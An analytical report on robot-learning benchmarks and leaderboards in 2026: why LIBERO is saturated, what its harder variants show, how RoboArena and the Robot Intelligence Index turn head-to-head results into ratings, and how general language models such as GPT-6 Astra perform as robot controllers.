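A test can be too easy even when its simulator is accurate. LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, appeared in 2023 as a test of how well robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It provides 50 human demonstrations for each of 130 tasks. Most developers now train on these demonstrations and report success rates on 40 of the tasks, in four groups of ten, with 50 trials per task. In one group, LIBERO-Object, a single arm puts a named grocery item in a basket.

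Many policies now succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, and the best exceed 98%. GPT-6 Astra has also come close to a perfect score. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a tin of soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the policy's movements.

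Their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, makes five kinds of change, one at a time. The table gives average success rates for three models: OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with about 7 billion parameters; π0.5; and the smaller of Singh and Kanjilal's two RageVLA policies, both from November 2026.

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | above 90% | above 90% | 96% |
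| Look of the objects | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Positions of the objects (swapped) | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| The task itself | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| *Average of the five changes* | 52% | 53% | 72% |

The average makes OpenVLA and π0.5 look partly competent, but it mixes two very different groups of results. A policy that repeats a memorised movement will pass when only the colours or the wording change, because the movement still works, but it will fail when the bottle is moved.

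High scores on reworded instructions are weak evidence that a policy understands language. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of altered LIBERO tasks, reports that policies tend to ignore the instruction completely. They can often work out the task from the scene, since each training scene looks much the same every time. Success also fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting pose.

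A flaw in the test partly explains the near-zero scores on changed tasks. LIBERO's standard software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which LIBERO-PRO leaves unchanged, so a policy may receive the old instruction but be scored on the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent rerun in which π0.5 scored 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. They could not establish which instruction was used for each score on the public leaderboard, so their lead over π0.5 on changed tasks may be 52% to 26% rather than 52% to 1%.

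The evidence that π0.5 fails when objects are moved is stronger, because its success rate falls steadily with distance. Singh and Kanjilal ran 200 trials at each distance on LIBERO-Object, where π0.5 never failed in the usual layout. It succeeded in about 91% of trials when the target object was 7 centimetres from its usual place, about 60% at 14 centimetres, about 9% at 28 and none at 35. However, half of the trials at 35 centimetres were impossible for any policy, because the object was out of reach or the basket was no longer on the table.

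Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorised their movements. But *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by some of the same researchers, argues that such failures do not by themselves establish memorisation. A policy might detect that the bottle has moved but lack the skill to reach it from a new angle.

### Where the variants stand in late 2026

RageVLA shows how much the training data matter. Singh and Kanjilal moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations, adapted the recorded movements to fit, and kept the 132,610 new demonstrations that worked in simulation. They also gave the policy a separate vision module that lists each object and its position. When they shuffled the positions in this list but left the camera images unchanged, success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was acting on the listed positions rather than replaying a fixed path. RageVLA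 has 0.21 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal did not test the new data and the vision module separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

Other methods have narrowed the gap. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that scores 57% on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks and 58% on moved objects, though it does much worse than π0.5 when only the instruction's wording or the objects' appearance changes.

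Language models can also write a control program for each task instead of steering the arm directly. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that such programs succeeded in 92–100% of trials on every LIBERO-Object task with moved objects, which leaves little room for improvement on that part of the test. On one task from another group of tasks, they succeeded in only 31–49% of trials. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) added a second model that looks for scene changes that make the program fail, so that the first model can repair it. With the second model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 reached 82.6% across three LIBERO variants, compared with 71.1% for the stronger Fable 5.2 without it.

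LIBERO-Plus is becoming saturated too. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80% over 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, without extra training on the variants.

LIBERO-Pro2.0, from October 2026, adds changes that happen while the robot is working, such as an object that moves after the robot has started towards it. It tested 17 policies, which succeeded in 64–98.5% of ordinary trials, 34–71% of trials with changes made beforehand, and 35–82% of trials with changes made along the way. The ranking also changed. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 97.8% to 93.3% on the ordinary tasks but lost to it by 70% to 74% when changes came during the trial. These results come from only eight tasks, so the exact order could easily differ on another eight.

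### What a saturated score proves

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. In the LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests, the two best policies on the ordinary tasks scored 97.8% and 98.5%. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 5,800 trials of each policy, according to the formula for comparing two policies. That is nearly three times the 2,000 trials in a standard LIBERO run.

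Benchmarks saturate partly because policies improve, but also because developers train on demonstrations from the same simulated scenes used in the test, and can rerun the test as often as they like and keep the version that does best. The X2Real report warns that a developer could even fix the random numbers that set up each scene, or have the policy memorise particular scenes. Benchmark designers now try to keep training and testing apart. SimplerEnv and RoboLab test policies trained on real robots, and X2Real collects its training demonstrations in one kind of setting and tests policies both there and in others. The best policy on X2Real succeeded in 54% of trials in familiar conditions and 34% in new ones.

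These newer benchmarks are far from saturated. The best policy on RoboLab, π0.5, succeeded in 28% of trials, and the best policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks succeeded in under 9%.

A score of 98% on LIBERO shows that a policy can learn 40 tasks from demonstrations and repeat them reliably when almost nothing changes, which is roughly what a fixed job in a laundry requires. It gives very little evidence of how well the policy generalises.

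π0.5's collapse on LIBERO-PRO reflects how the tested version was trained and doesn't set a limit on what the underlying model could learn. That version had learned LIBERO from demonstrations in which each object stood in nearly the same place every time, so its training did little to teach it to look for the object elsewhere. Other versions of π0.5 have tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes.

Better scores on the variants need the same caution. RageVLA's vision module recognises only LIBERO's objects, and it learned their positions from the simulator's labels. Singh and Kanjilal do not claim that it works outside LIBERO. Yoo and colleagues have stronger evidence of transfer. They ran programs refined entirely in simulation on a real arm, and the programs succeeded in 92.5% of trials on four new tasks. Programs written without the second model failed every time.

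### A humanoid that plays the piano but cannot load a dishwasher

On November 25, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark for general language models rather than trained robot policies. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The ten tasks range from household chores to light factory work.

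For each task, the model gets five practice trials, each in a new scene. It may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. A success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer. The final score is the average over the ten tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 71.0, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, at 53.7. Astra completed the task in 61 of its 100 scored trials, Fable 5.2 in 43 and Sol in 41.

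Astra's score of 71 combines perfect results on four tasks with much weaker results overall on the other six. It succeeded in every trial of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Every other model was also perfect on this last task, navigation. The four tasks account for 400 of Astra's 710 points and 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 trials.

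None of those 21 successes came from the laundry task, in which the robot has to move clothes from a chair into a washing machine. No model got a single item into the drum. Results on the dishwasher task were nearly as bad, with a total of five dishes ending up in the rack across all models and 90 trials. The leading model would give a household almost no help with these two chores, and there was no difference between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked models in walking across a room.

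Models can still improve on the benchmark as a whole, but parts of it are already saturated. The navigation task no longer separates the models, and most of them play the full melody in most trials. The average may also rise without progress on housework. A model that never racked a dish or loaded a shirt would still score 80 if it were perfect on the other eight tasks.

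## Head-to-head ratings and combined indices

Success rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly, as π0.5's results on RoboChallenge and RoboDojo showed. Asking only which of two policies does better on the same task avoids part of this problem. If enough of these comparisons overlap, they can place dozens of policies on one scale, including policies that nobody has run side by side.

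### RoboArena: blind comparisons on tasks of the tester's choosing

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares robot policies head to head at seven academic institutions. Each site uses the same equipment, a single Franka arm with a two-finger gripper on a movable table, but testers choose their own tasks. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the tester only their network addresses. The tester then arranges a scene, writes an instruction such as "put the tape in the drawer", and runs one policy after the other from closely matched starting positions. Afterwards the tester gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one was better and explains why in a sentence or two.

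A tester's stated preference often provides information that the progress scores don't. The preference and the scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, usually because both policies earned the same score but the tester still preferred one. In one comparison, both policies put a cup on the table, but one then returned to its resting position while the other kept grabbing at the cup.

RoboArena gives up RoboDojo's controlled conditions for more variety. The scenes only have to match within a pair, so the lighting, furniture and task can change from one pair to the next. This variation means RoboArena can't isolate the effect of a single factor, such as the camera angle.

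### From preferences to ratings

The standard way to turn such results into a ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives every policy a strength θ and assumes that the chance of policy A beating policy B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The odds of A winning are then e^(θ_A − θ_B). A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Published ratings usually rescale the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

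odds = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons, or odds of three to one, and B beats C at two to one. These odds correspond to leads of 191 and 120 points, so A is 311 points ahead of C. The model predicts that A would beat C at six to one, even if the two have never been compared.

That prediction can fail if the policies have different specialities. A might beat B mostly on folding tasks but lose to C whenever a task involves a tool. Task difficulty also affects how much a comparison reveals. If A and B complete a medium task 60% and 40% of the time, A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons and B alone in 16%. On an easy task, with rates of 98% and 96%, both succeed about 94% of the time, so the comparison gives very little evidence of which policy is better.

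Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model. Their version assigns comparisons to hidden groups of tasks, 60 by default, and estimates how common and how difficult each group is and how well each policy suits it. A wins a comparison if it solves the task and B does not:

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × q_A,t × (1 − q_B,t)

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t, and q is a policy's chance of solving a task in that group. The algorithm infers the groups from the pattern of wins and losses, without labels.

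To check the rankings against something close to the truth, the researchers had the tester follow each of 612 blind comparisons by running the other five policies in the pool on the same task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 trials. They then ranked the policies by average progress over all the trials. The table compares this reference ranking with rankings from the 612 pairs alone and from a conventional test, in which each policy made 44 attempts spread over 17 fixed tasks. The last column is the mean maximum rank violation, the measure introduced for simulators, in percentage points of progress.

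| Ranking method | Pearson correlation with reference | Rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixed test | 0.69 | 13 |
| Pairs, Elo (updates ratings after each result) | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry with task groups | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Pairs, average progress score | 0.98 | 1.1 |

The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena. The reference ranking uses the same scenes and testers as the pairs, and 1,224 of its 4,284 trials are the paired trials, whereas the conventional test used other tasks. The last row has a further advantage because the reference is also an average of progress scores. Sample size does not explain the result, since about 100 comparisons, or 200 trials, were enough for a good ranking, fewer than the conventional test's 308 trials. For ranking general policies, testing a wide range of tasks seems to be more useful than carefully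 repeating a few.

### RoboArena in 2026

By 17 July 2026, RoboArena's public record had grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). Companies had started to care about their rankings. In June, Spirit v1.6, a model from the Hangzhou company Spirit AI, took first place with 1,924 points. eWeek's *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking* lists two Nvidia projects behind it, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881 points and DreamZero with 1,763. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that Nvidia's model had led for two days. Spirit AI said no Chinese model had topped the leaderboard before, according to Feng's *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (2026).

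On the usual 400-point scale, a 43-point lead means Spirit's model would win about 56% of comparisons against Nvidia's. It would take roughly 500 head-to-head tests to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage that small. Spirit's model had relatively few results at the time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes it as competing for the top spot "with low confidence" and mentions that RoboArena had begun to flag models with few results.

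RoboArena gives a team one credit for each comparison it runs, which the team can use for a comparison involving its own policy. This keeps the supply of testers in line with demand, but many of the testers are therefore competitors. In mid-June, Pertsch (2026) reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen evidence of manipulation over several weeks and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. Some teams had volunteered as testers and then often failed to complete the comparisons assigned to them.

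Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking even if every recorded result is accurate. Developers host their own policies, so a team could notice from its server traffic that it was testing its own model. Suppose the model would win half its comparisons if all were finished. If the team abandoned one in three of those it was about to lose, the model would have 50 recorded wins for every 33 losses, which would add about 70 points to its rating. Atreya and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not studied dishonest testers.

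### One scale for many benchmarks

RoboArena compares policies on one type of robot. The Robot Intelligence Index, which Playground published in November 2026, tries to combine results from many simulated and real benchmarks. It rates each system by its odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, with 400 points again meaning ten times the odds. Averaging the scores would not work because 28% on RoboLab may be a better result than 90% on LIBERO, and few systems have been tested on every benchmark. Under the index, two systems with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third system that shares a benchmark with each.

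*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that does a similar job for general AI models and underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates capability without using release dates or computing power, so it does not build a trend over time into the estimates.

π0, the best policy in the Robot Intelligence Index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, has 2051. The difference is 801 points, and 10^(801/400) is almost exactly 100, so Astra should outscore π0 on about 99 benchmarks in 100. Playground's own figure is 104 to one.

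Readers can easily mistake odds of this kind for a success rate. On Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard, π0 completed 27 of 420 trials (6.4%) in one group of tasks, 16 of 840 (1.9%) in another and 1 of 220 (0.5%) in the third. If a rival with a 12% chance of success on each trial in the first group also made 420 independent attempts, it would outscore π0 in more than 99 of 100 repetitions of the test, but it would still fail about 88% of its trials. For the same difference in skill, a longer test makes the odds more lopsided.

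The ratings also depend on which benchmarks go into the index. In October 2026, four general language models took a simulated test called RoboColiseum (a different project from RoboColosseum). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four did better than specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Adding several instruction-following or spatial benchmarks to an index would therefore move language models up, while adding pouring tests would move them down, even if the robots stayed the same. Some new models also have very few results; GPT-6.2 Sol's rating, for example, is based on a single robot benchmark.

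Playground invites developers to submit their models for evaluation, so the companies it ranks are also potential customers. This conflict of interest is a reason for outsiders to recompute the index, but it isn't evidence that the ratings are wrong. Nvidia has a similar conflict because it helped build RoboArena, runs RoboLab's tests with its own staff, and had the top model on RoboLab in June.

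### The jump since September

According to Playground, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Each doubling corresponds to 120 rating points.

The two-year figure is an average over a period of uneven growth. Playground reports that the odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. The leader's final odds of 104 to one imply odds of about 12 to one in August 2026 and about 5 to one a year earlier. The odds doubled roughly every four or five months up to August 2025, then every nine or ten months for a year, and then about once a month. The recent jump looks larger compared with the slow year before it than with the whole record.

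Two releases also account for about three-quarters of the three-month gain, adding 281 points in eight days. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the leader's odds from about 20:1 to 50:1, and GPT-6.2 Astra then doubled them. From late August until the day before the first release, the odds had been doubling about every three months, which is faster than the two-year trend but much slower than the recent one. Policies built specifically for robots have stayed on the slower trend.

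Playground also counts the tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time on five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, a measure that doesn't depend on rivals. The share of such tasks rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months. A task counts as soon as its success rate reaches the threshold, so a small improvement on many tasks just below 80% could produce a large rise. Even so, the measure uses absolute success rates, which makes it hard to dismiss the acceleration as an artefact of the rating formula. The change was most abrupt on precision tasks, where Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds.

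The top of the ranking has also shifted to much newer systems. In June, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* noted that older policies, especially π0.5, had stayed near the top for a long time. By late November, nine of the index's ten best systems were less than three months old.

**Coding ability.** General language models mostly control robots by writing code, so better programmers should make better robot controllers. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the index and results on 13 coding benchmarks. It then used the trend among the 13 models released before October to predict newer models' ratings from their coding results. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above its prediction, which makes its odds of winning a head-to-head comparison nine times higher than expected. Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points above,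 which triples its odds. Also accounting for general intelligence, as measured by Artificial Analysis's index, reduces these gaps only slightly, to 362 and 186 points. Earlier models typically fall within 90 to 160 points of the trend line.

A larger gain in coding can come with a smaller gain in robot rating. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, although its average percentile on the coding benchmarks is only seven points higher (86 against 79). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, by 20 percentile points in coding (84 against 64) but by only 70 points in robot rating.

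Playground believes that some laboratories have started to train their models specifically for robot use, but concedes that public results cannot establish the cause. The explanation fits the pattern well, particularly since Gemini 4 Carbon stayed near the line. Other explanations are possible. Percentiles leave little room for improvement near the top, so they may understate how much better the newest models are at coding. A better control interface could also raise a robot score without any robot training.

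### Two projections for late 2027

The two trends lead to very different forecasts. Playground applies both trends to the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, where the best language model now completes about one task in ten.

| | November 2026 | After a year at the two-year pace | After a year at the pace since September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in odds of outscoring π0 | – | about 5-fold | over 1,300-fold |
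| Hardest tasks completed | 1 in 10 | about a quarter | about 9 in 10 |
| Time per completed task | 30 minutes | about 12 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Model cost per completed task | $115 | about $46 | about $12 |

The predicted savings in time and money come entirely from fewer failures. At one success in ten, $115 and 30 minutes per completed task work out to about $11.50 and three minutes per attempt. When nearly every attempt succeeds, the cost of a completed task approaches the cost of one attempt. Lowering it well below $12 would require cheaper models or shorter attempts, which the projection doesn't include.

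Forecasting success rates also requires converting the odds of outscoring a rival into the odds of completing a task. In the faster projection, success rises from one in ten to nine in ten, so the odds of completing a task rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, while the odds of outscoring π0 rise more than 1,300-fold. In the slower projection, the odds of completing a task rise threefold and the odds of outscoring π0 rise fivefold. Both imply that a tenfold rise in the odds of outscoring a rival corresponds to roughly a four- or fivefold rise in the odds of completing a task. If this relationship changes as robots reach harder parts of a task, the forecast will be wrong even if the rating rises exactly on schedule. The index may also run out of tests, because on the faster path the leader's odds against π0 would reach about 140,000 to one by November 2027, which no collection of benchmarks could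 measure directly.

There is very little evidence about which pace to expect. The leading rating changes only when somebody releases a better model, and two releases in one month account for most of the recent trend's steepness. Playground measured the trend six days after the second release, when the slope was near its steepest. If no better system appeared for another three months, the same gain would be spread over twice the time, and the doubling time would grow to around ten weeks.

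The two releases are consistent with opposite explanations. Laboratories may have neglected robot control until this autumn, in which case their first serious attempt may have produced the easy gains, and progress would slow down again. Or they may have made robot control a regular part of training, in which case each new model could bring a similar improvement. Either explanation would account for a large jump in November 2026, and they differ only in what would follow. Extending either trend is risky, since extending a line fitted to precision-task results from the year before August would have meant forecasting no progress.

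The forecasts soon diverge, however. From a score of 2051, the leader would reach about 2360 by late February 2027 at the recent pace and about 2120 at the two-year pace. By the same conversion, those scores correspond to success rates of about 25% and 13% on the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. The success rate is the better figure to watch because it doesn't depend on which other benchmarks or rivals have been added to the index, and a hundred independent trials would probably distinguish 25% from 13%.

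## General language models as robot controllers in 2026

In July 2026, the best general language model completed about 5% of tasks on the LIBERO benchmark when it controlled a simulated robot arm by itself. By October, a newer model succeeded in more than 95% of trials on longer and altered versions of LIBERO. But the newer model also had demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model itself. Models like these, which their makers sell mainly for coding and office work, account for most of the recent jump in the robot index.

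### Anthropic's tests in July

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on a simulated arm, a four-legged robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid and toy problems such as balancing a pole. It also varied the control interface. A model could command the motors or the gripper directly, write a control program in Python, train its own policy, or supervise a policy that others had trained.

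When a model controlled the arm directly, it chose a small gripper movement, received new images and force readings, and then chose the next movement. Each model made 200 attempts, five on each of 40 LIBERO tasks. Claude Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 attempts (5.5%), while many models never completed a task.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it, although it still rarely completed the task. When nearly every trial fails, scores for these intermediate steps may be the only sign of improvement, but they can mislead. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes during the tasks.

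A small change to the interface made more difference than the choice of model. Berman and colleagues let the models move a red cross around the gripper's camera image to find out which object lay under it and how far away that object was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects, which contain similar information, hardly helped.

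Every language model also did far better when it supervised a trained policy than when it controlled the robot directly. The policy, a VLA called MolmoAct, proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On the standard tasks, however, every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, for example, often replaced movements that would have worked. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, Mythos Preview succeeded in a fair share of trials.

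Balance was harder, because a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright and the models took between two and a half and five seconds to produce one. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator between commands in the tests with legged robots and toy problems, to estimate what a faster model could do. Even with these pauses, no model got the humanoid up from the floor. They did not pause the arm tests, because an arm bolted to a bench stays in place between commands. The 5.5% figure therefore already includes any harm from delay.

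### The first tests of GPT-6 Astra

The week after GPT-6 Astra's release on September 3, Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI robotics employee, posted pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge that Astra had painted with a cheap robot arm. Williams reports that the results were astonishingly good after five attempts.

Robocurve tested Astra on real robot arms. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The 95% Wilson intervals for the true success rates are 76–99% and 3–30%, so even 20 trials per task are enough to show a real difference. Both tasks involve picking up an object and putting it down, but the puzzle piece has to be in exactly the right place, whereas the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

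These were only small tests on tasks that Robocurve had chosen. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on all 42 of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, 50 times each. The model used three camera images to choose where each gripper should go. It could make up to 100 of these decisions per trial, and the simulator paused during each one. The researchers ran an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, through the same software and compared both models with 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which was DM0.5.

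| RoboDojo tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| *Average success rate* | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

Astra came first overall, but its lead depends on the Open tasks, for which the trained policies had no demonstrations. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would lead Astra 23.7% to 20.4%. The Open tasks are a fair test of generality, but the overall lead does not show that Astra was better at handling objects. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies did not have.

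The results on single tasks are even more uneven. Astra solved an equation with blocks in 40% of trials, while no trained policy reached 5%. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched the opponent's play but never completed the task. A policy called GalaxeaVLA succeeded in 90% of trials.

Trained policies were also improving quickly. Their best score on these tasks was 8.8% in early July, and it more than doubled in about two months without the use of Astra.

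Zhang and colleagues also began RoboDojo's real-robot tests, but stopped because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. Astra therefore has no official real-robot score, and its simulated score does not reflect this problem.

### Pairing Astra with a trained policy

Other groups published tests within weeks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists five technical reports on Astra as a policy for handling objects, and notes that each concentrates on particular benchmarks or settings. One of the broadest is *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), in which the robotics company Galbot compared Astra alone with Astra supervising π0.5. In the gripper tests, π0.5 proposed a sequence of 50 movements, and Astra either let the first few run or substituted a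 short correction.

| Test (ten tasks, five trials each) | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, success rate | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| RoboLab, success rate | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| Simulated robot hands, progress score | 17 | 62 | 44 |

π0.5 had trained on demonstrations of the RoboDojo and robot-hand tasks, but not on RoboLab's. Where it knew the task, it supplied most of the movement. On RoboDojo, 86% of the executed steps followed its proposals, and Astra's corrections in the rest were enough to triple its published success rate. On RoboLab, where π0.5 often failed, its proposals may have got in Astra's way. However, the difference between 98% and 92% is only three trials and could easily be due to chance.

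This appears to reverse the July result, in which supervision made a trained policy worse. Astra is probably a better supervisor than the July models, but the choice of tasks matters too. Berman and colleagues used tasks that MolmoAct already did well, so most changes could only do harm. The Galbot Team took six of its ten RoboDojo tasks from those on which π0.5 did worst, which left much room for improvement.

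Results outside tabletop work were mixed. Astra followed spoken-style directions through simulated buildings with 92% success, a higher rate than the trained navigation policies achieved in the same test. It failed all five attempts to specify a humanoid's whole-body movements over an obstacle course.

### Near-perfect scores, given enough time

The highest scores come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report on 12 benchmarks from the Chinese AI company SenseTime. When a benchmark had training demonstrations, the researchers let Astra study them before the test and use them to prepare a package of notes, reference movements, pictures and small programs. Each trial started afresh with a copy of this package, and the model itself did not change. On most benchmarks, the researchers also allowed up to ten times the official number of steps. This gave Astra time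 to correct its errors, but the scene was not reset after a mistake.

Under these conditions, Astra succeeded in more than 95% of trials on the LIBERO variants and on SIMPLE, a set of humanoid tasks. It reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, about three times its result at the standard limit. All published scores for trained policies use the standard limit, so Astra's 81.9% cannot be fairly compared with DM0.5's 19.3%. SenseTime's official leaderboard entry, which combines Astra, the demonstrations and π0.5, is closer to a fair comparison. It succeeded in 49% of trials.

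Zhang and colleagues had found instead that demonstrations lowered Astra's success rate. On matched trials, it fell from 23% to 18% when they showed Astra a single example of each task, and to 13% when the example was in words. Each example came from a different layout of the same scene, and Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied. SenseTime's method gave Astra many examples and time to turn them into reusable programs.

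The benefit shrinks as the test differs more from the demonstrations. RoboDojo's Open tasks have no demonstrations, and Astra did worse on them than on any other group in SenseTime's tests. Astra led the other systems on RoboLab, which also has no demonstrations, but the researchers call its success rate moderate. The Galbot Team's 98% was for only ten of RoboLab's 120 tasks, most of them simple jobs for one arm.

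Extra steps also cannot repair every error. In one trial, Astra knocked over a cup, set it upright and carried on pouring, but the liquid had already spilled onto the table. In another, it stored a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, then pulled the headphones off their stand while adjusting one earcup. It could also fail to detect an error. When a mug's handle overlapped with a peg in the camera image, Astra treated the mug as hung, and it ended up on the table.

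### Eight real robots

SenseTime's researchers then connected Astra to eight real robots, including single arms, a pair of robot hands, wheeled robots and a Unitree G1. This time Astra had no demonstrations and was normally limited to an hour of real time. A person judged each result and kept a hand near the emergency stop.

| Real-robot task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
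| Folding cloth (one arm) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things around a room | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

Eleven failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. But they are consistent with Robocurve's puzzle-piece results and the 4% on RoboDojo's precision tasks, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one robot.

Astra's performance depended heavily on what its cameras could see. In one task, it had to put a flower in a vase. When Astra had only one arm, its only close-up camera was on the wrist holding the flower, where it could not see the mouth of the vase, and Astra dropped the flower beside it. With two arms, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the vase, and then put the flower in. People who record demonstrations by teleoperation can usually see the scene for themselves and rarely move a camera this way,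 so policies trained on their recordings have little chance to learn to do it.

Astra failed all three grasps with the robot hands. After someone wrote a set of ready-made hand movements for it, it succeeded in three out of three. Any comparison of language models on real robots therefore also depends on how much help the engineers gave each model.

Taking more time is riskier on a real robot than in simulation. During repeated grasps, a robot hand reached 62°C and Astra had to stop. Both attempts at collecting flowers ended because the robot's torso overheated. When the gripper pressed too hard on the table, the arm's protective stop usually ended the trial.

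### What caused the jump

The improvement could come from better models, better interfaces, more time or training on robot data. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and keep the others constant. RoboDojo's simulated tasks are the best place to do this because two teams have already used them for such tests. The first row of the table comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*.

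| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| Astra sets gripper positions instead of joint angles | 9.7% | 15.6% |
| Astra chooses one to four movements at a time instead of one | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| π0.5 proposes movements, and Astra reviews four at a time | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| Astra studies the demonstrations | 15.6% | 29.7% |
| Astra studies the demonstrations and reviews π0.5's movements | 15.6% | 54.2% |
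| Up to ten times as many steps, with demonstrations | roughly 30% | 81.9% |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra had by far the largest effect, a 25-fold rise with the same software, so the interface alone cannot explain the improvement. But GPT-5.5 was not Astra's immediate predecessor. OpenAI compares Astra with the later GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the rise may have happened before September.

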